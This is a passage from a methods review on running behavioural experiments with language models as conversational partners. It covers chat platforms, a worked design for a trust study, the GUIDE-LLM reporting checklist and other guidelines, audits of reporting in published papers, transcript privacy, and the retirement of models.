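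| HARP | Its own platform | Not specified | Messages, time spent writing, deletions, pauses, response delay | Prompt, reply length, tone, model settings, timing of surveys |
| SCALE | oTree or its own page | OpenAI | Conversations, in an Amazon database | Limits on tokens, messages and chats |
| oTree GPT | oTree | OpenAI | Conversations, in oTree's own data | No usage limits documented |
| Costello and colleagues' template | Qualtrics | Many, through an intermediary called OpenRouter | Conversations, in the survey data | Limits on tokens and rounds |

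Simple Chat is the most flexible for sampling, because the survey can choose the model and system prompt separately for each participant. Its limits on turns and tokens are off by default, so researchers must set them to keep conversations similar in length. Simple Chat also lets researchers read conversations while the study is running, which is useful for safety but could tempt them to adjust a prompt.

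*HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the participant's side of the conversation. Deletions and pauses while typing could show that someone hesitated before agreeing with the partner, which a transcript would miss. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on these measures alone because people's typing habits differ so much. They have not yet collected data for their example study.

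A shared platform removes one difference between laboratories, which is how the chat window looks and behaves. Nobody has tested whether participants behave the same way on different platforms. None of these tools ensures that the partner says what the researcher intended, so the transcript checks are still necessary.

### A two-arm trust study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people trust a warm AI adviser more than a neutral one. Each participant chooses between two savings accounts six times, and an adviser openly labelled as an AI makes a recommendation each time. The main outcome is a trust rating, and the second is how often participants accept a bad recommendation.

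The software sets in advance which recommendations are bad, two out of six in both conditions, and inserts the sentence that states each recommendation. The model writes everything else, including answers to questions. This makes the adviser equally accurate in both conditions, so any difference in reliance can't come from better advice.

Ten people outside the team each write a pair of prompts from the same definition of warmth, which includes using the participant's name and acknowledging any worry before answering. Both prompts in a pair limit replies to between 40 and 60 words, and neither mentions trust. The researcher runs every pair on two models at their default temperatures. One is a commercial snapshot that will stay available until the study ends, and the other is an open-weights model on the university's machines. When the company withdraws the snapshot, other laboratories can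 still repeat the half of the study that used the open-weights model.

After simulated conversations and a pilot with 100 people, two raters check the adviser's behavior. When a participant expresses a worry, the adviser should acknowledge it in at least 90% of the warm conversations and at most 10% of the neutral ones. It should also defend the bad recommendations equally well in both conditions. The researcher rewrites and retests any pair of prompts that fails, without looking at the pilot's trust ratings, and then puts the prompts, threshold and analysis in a public archive.

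For the main study, the researcher recruits 2,000 people and assigns 50 to each of the 40 combinations of condition, prompt pair and model, running all the combinations at the same time. The researcher also sends canary prompts every morning. If they reveal a change, the researcher pauses recruitment, notes the date and later reports the results from before and after the change separately. The analysis includes everyone who was assigned a partner, even people whose adviser refused to continue.

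If the effect of warmth varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 0.10, this design estimates the average effect to within about 0.13 standard deviations. It has roughly an 87% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. A study with one pair would have a narrower margin of error, about 0.09, but that margin would apply only to its own two prompts. The design is much less sensitive to differences between models, because the effect of warmth would have to differ between them by about 0.26 for the study to detect the difference reliably.

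The controls add little to the budget. At the rate Becker and colleagues paid for their AI leader, 12,000 replies would cost about $4. A model 50 times as expensive would cost about $200, far less than paying 2,000 participants. If two raters each spent four minutes on each of 200 transcripts from the main study, the checking would take about 27 hours in total. Most of the extra work is writing, piloting and rewriting 20 prompts instead of two before recruitment.

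## What must a paper report so that others can repeat the study?

Another laboratory could repeat the savings-account study by rerunning the original analysis on the original data, by recruiting new participants to talk with the same adviser, or by writing its own prompts, choosing its own model and testing whether warmth still raises trust.

Researchers don't agree on what to call the different ways of repeating a study. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, uses "reproducibility" when another team gets the same result with the original team's materials, and "replicability" when it gets the same result with materials it developed itself. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) quote these definitions in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, but note that other communities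 use the words in contradictory ways.

| Aim | Participants | Partner | What other researchers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis | Original | Original | Data, transcripts, any scores a model gave them, analysis code |
| Repeat the study | New | Same implementation | Snapshot, prompts, settings, chat interface, what participants were told |
| Test the claim | New | New implementation | Definition of the treatment, record of what the partner did, outcome measures |

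Rerunning the analysis can reveal mistakes in the code or statistics and does not require access to the model that played the partner. Repeating the study shows whether new participants respond in the same way. The model's replies will differ even with identical settings, but they will come from the same range of possible replies.

The exact prompt is less useful to a laboratory that tests the claim with its own prompts. That laboratory needs to know which sentences in the original prompt were meant to define warmth, and how warm the adviser was in practice. Suppose the original adviser acknowledged people's worries in 90% of conversations and the new one did so in 50%. That difference could explain a smaller effect in the new study, but readers could see this only if the original paper reported the 90%.

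### GUIDE-LLM

In July 2026, Feuerriegel and colleagues published GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural science, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covers every use of language models, from labelling text to talking with participants.

They used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives its opinions over several rounds. A core team of ten drafted 29 possible items, and 68 experts rated each on a five-point scale. The team then merged and reworded items, leaving 22. In the second round, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each one, and 14 items received more than two-thirds of the votes, the threshold for inclusion. The table shows the votes on the items that matter most for a conversational partner.

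| Item | Votes to include | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of access | 100% | Core |
| Exact prompts | 98.8% | Core |
| Settings | 93.8% | Core |
| Access mode | 85.0% | Core |
| Code | 85.0% | Core |
| Memory between sessions | 78.8% | Core |
| Conversation transcripts | 66.2% | Optional |
| Comparison with other models or methods | 48.8% | Optional |
| Reasons for the prompt's design | 36.2% | Optional |

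A study that runs for several weeks should give the first and last dates of access, in case the provider changed the model in between. Papers should also report the access mode, including whether the researchers used a website or a programming interface and whether the model received an ongoing conversation or separate requests. It also helps to report how much of the conversation the model received. Castiello and colleagues sent only the last eight turns in two of their experiments, so the model could reply without access to what a participant had said earlier.

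The settings include temperature, length limits and, for reasoning models, how much reasoning the researchers allowed. The memory item covers the risk that one conversation influences the next. On the form, researchers give the full text of the prompts and any revisions during the study, and state whether they made those revisions in response to interim outputs. Code can reveal details that a written description leaves out, such as what the software does when the model refuses to answer.

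Transcripts missed the checklist's threshold by one vote, with 53 of the 80 experts in favour. Several experts told the core team informally that they had rejected items they considered valuable because the items applied only to some studies. That is reasonable for a checklist that must also suit studies in which a model labels newspaper articles. But in an experiment with a confederate, the transcripts are the only full record of the treatment each participant received, and a comparison of models or prompts is the only direct evidence of implementation-level variation.

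The core items are therefore most useful for rerunning an analysis or repeating a study with the same partner. Much of the information a laboratory would need to test the claim with a new partner is optional.

The final core list also leaves out what participants were told. In the first round, 77% of the experts who gave an opinion favoured an item on disclosure and debriefing. The core team merged it into a general item on ethics, which received only 56% support in the second round and became optional. Researchers can therefore complete all 14 core items without reporting whether participants believed their partner was human, although that belief made a clear difference in Ballot and colleagues' vaccine study. No core item specifically covers reply delays or the number of turns, and a paper about a confederate should report both.

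Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their process. The experts were also the paper's authors, and the offer of co-authorship may have influenced them. Of the 80 experts, 68 were based in North America or Europe. Nobody could abstain in the second round, so some experts may have voted on matters outside their expertise. The panel added no new items, which gave the core team's first draft a lot of influence. Feuerriegel and colleagues also accept that researchers can treat any checklist as a box-ticking exercise, and they describe reporting the settings as a first step that does not guarantee reproducibility.

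### An experiment that used the checklist

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, completed the form for an experiment with 968 Americans. In three short text conversations, each participant was asked to support a partner, played by GPT-4o, who had a problem such as a lost job or a parent with cancer. Between conversations, some received feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos, some had both and the rest had neither. The coach raised scores for empathic communication by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55 and the combination by 1.26.

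Another laboratory could find most of what it needs to repeat the study in the completed form and the materials it points to. The researchers set the temperature to zero for the partner and the coach, and told the partner to write no more than three sentences at a time. They included the prompts in the supplement and put the data, code and de-identified transcripts in a public archive. The temperature entry is especially useful, because a laboratory that used the default setting would give its participants a partner whose replies varied more.

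The entry for the model, however, is just "gpt-4o", with no snapshot or access date. The instruction printed beside it is to avoid broad labels such as "GPT-4", with a dated name given as an example. GPT-4o has had several snapshots, and in the British persuasion experiments one snapshot's effect was more than a third larger than another's. A laboratory that wanted to repeat the empathy study would have to guess which snapshot to use, and run the study before OpenAI shuts GPT-4o down in January 2027.

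Omitting the GPT-4o version does not bias the comparison between coached and uncoached participants, because the software assigned people at random and everyone talked with partners that ran on GPT-4o. But GPT-4o also coached participants and scored the conversations, so the descriptions of the treatment and the outcome measure are incomplete too. Kumar and colleagues partly addressed the scoring problem by asking 150 other people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. The ranking based on these choices had a correlation of 0.75 with GPT-4o's scores.

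### Guidelines in other fields

The software-engineering guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, first submitted in August 2025 and since revised, are more demanding. They separate requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). Researchers must state the exact model version, the settings they chose and the date of the study in the paper itself. They must also publish every prompt unless confidentiality prevents it, and should explain how they developed the prompts.

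The guidelines are also stricter than GUIDE-LLM, which makes transcripts and comparisons between models optional. Under the guidelines, researchers should publish full conversation logs and include an open model for comparison. In studies of how people use language models, the logs are compulsory unless they could identify anonymous participants or reveal confidential information, and even then the paper must summarise them. None of the guidelines' seven study types quite covers a confederate. The closest is the study of how people use a language model, but the model in such a study is normally a tool and does not play a part for the researcher.

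Baltes and colleagues also recommend reporting the system fingerprint, a code that some providers return with each reply to identify the configuration of their servers. Researchers can use it to notice changes during a study, but another laboratory cannot use it to restore the earlier configuration, because users cannot request a configuration by its fingerprint.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much to publish. According to Baltes and colleagues, human-computer interaction guidelines by Navarro and others favour choosing which prompts to disclose by how central each one is to the paper's claims. This would save time and space in a paper with dozens of minor prompts. Selective disclosure makes little difference for a confederate, because its system prompt is always central.

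*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant et al., 2025) is the equivalent for healthcare. Of its 19 main items and 50 subitems, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every kind of study. The guideline covers details such as the patient population and where the model fits into a patient's care, which would be important in a trial of a medical chatbot but irrelevant to most experiments on trust or persuasion.

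### What published papers report

Before these checklists existed, many papers left out basic information. Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, reviewed 153 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Of these, 59 (about 40%) did not release their prompts, and few justified their choice of model. Authors often raised concerns about reproducibility in their papers, yet the great majority studied closed models, which a company can change or withdraw.

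Angermeir and colleagues found similar gaps in 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Fifty reported their prompts and 29 gave the temperature. Eight identified the model only by terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". Of the 18 papers whose shared materials looked complete enough to run, ten did not specify the model snapshot in those materials.

In one attempted reproduction, Angermeir and colleagues tested a paper's report that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. Their 15 new runs averaged about 52%, and the best reached 56%. The paper had not named the GPT-4 snapshot, so they had to pick one. They could not tell whether the gap came from the snapshot or from some other difference between the original setup and their own.

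These audits cover many uses of language models, but there seems to be no similar audit of experiments that use them as confederates. Reporting may be better in behavioural science, where supplements often include full experimental materials, or it may be worse, because fewer authors are familiar with model snapshots and sampling settings.

There is little evidence that checklists make studies easier to repeat. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found modest improvements in recent years, as more conferences began to review authors' code and data. But the earlier papers in the sample came from a wide range of publications and the later ones from only three leading conferences, which could explain some of the improvement.

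Formal certification has not solved the problem. The ACM awards badges to papers after reviewers examine their materials. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the papers with a badge for reusable materials did not meet its requirements a year after the review. Four had incomplete materials, three had code that did not work, and one had inadequate instructions. Some of the code may have worked when the reviewers tried it, since software can stop running when other programs change.

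GUIDE-LLM is too new for anyone to compare papers published before and after it. The empathy study suggests that a form can prompt researchers to share a great deal but still miss the one detail on which all 80 experts agreed. Journals could prevent that omission by having an editor check the model entry for a dated version. The GUIDE-LLM instructions also advise researchers to fill in the form during the study, when they can still look up the version and settings.

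### Transcripts and privacy

Baltes and colleagues argue that researchers can share conversations with language models more easily than conversations between people, which are often confidential. That advantage does not apply to an experiment with a confederate, because a participant wrote half of every transcript. In the quarrel experiment, people described real conflicts with relatives and friends, who might recognise the argument even after names are removed.

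Publishing only the model's half of a conversation would still reveal much of what the participant said, because a responsive model repeats it. Role-play reduces the risk of exposing personal information but does not remove it. Participants in the empathy study were responding to invented troubles, yet some mentioned having been through the same thing.

Researchers therefore have to plan for sharing before they collect any data. They should tell participants in the consent form who will be able to read the conversations, and that the company running the model may store or inspect messages even if it does not use them for training. The GUIDE-LLM form includes a question about this, but Kumar and colleagues mentioned only the de-identified data they shared.

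If the full transcripts are too sensitive to publish, an archive can restrict them to researchers who agree to protect them. The paper can still include a table listing each conversation's length, any refusals and how often the partner followed the prompt. The simulated conversations from pretesting contain no participants' secrets, so researchers can publish them in full.

The form also allows "representative examples", but a random sample is better because readers cannot tell how representative a few hand-picked conversations are. If the partner departed from its role in 5% of conversations, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Researchers should redact the sampled transcripts without replacing the awkward ones.

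### After the model is retired

At least four of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce had used models that were later withdrawn. One of those studies had found that adding certain information to a prompt improved a model's summaries of computer code. Only one of its three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was still available, and the paper had not named the snapshot. With the snapshot that Angermeir and colleagues chose, the added information still slightly improved summaries of Java code but worsened summaries of Python and PHP code.

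Other researchers can still use the saved data to check the statistics or to code the transcripts again and see whether the partner followed its instructions. If a model scored the outcome, they will need the original scores, because that model may also be unavailable. They can also show the old conversations to new people, as Kumar and colleagues did when they asked 150 raters to compare pairs of conversations. This tests how the conversations look to an outsider, which may differ from how they felt to the participant.

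An open-weights model avoids the problem if the laboratory keeps a copy. Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting a checksum, a short code calculated from the model's file, so that others can confirm they have exactly the same version.

Once a company retires a commercial model, researchers can collect new data only with a different partner. They can choose one by replaying parts of the old transcripts, as in pretesting, and comparing each candidate's replies with the original model's. If the company announces the shutdown early enough, the original team can also run the old partner and its likely successor side by side with new participants. Any difference in the results would then come from the partners or from chance, not from a change in the kind of people who took part.

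Without that overlap, a failed repetition is harder to interpret. Suppose a warm adviser raised trust in the original study but not in the repetition. If the transcripts show that the new adviser acknowledged people's worries much less often, the repetition was a weak test of the claim. If both advisers did so equally often, the original effect may have depended on something else about the old model or the original participants, or it may have been due to chance.
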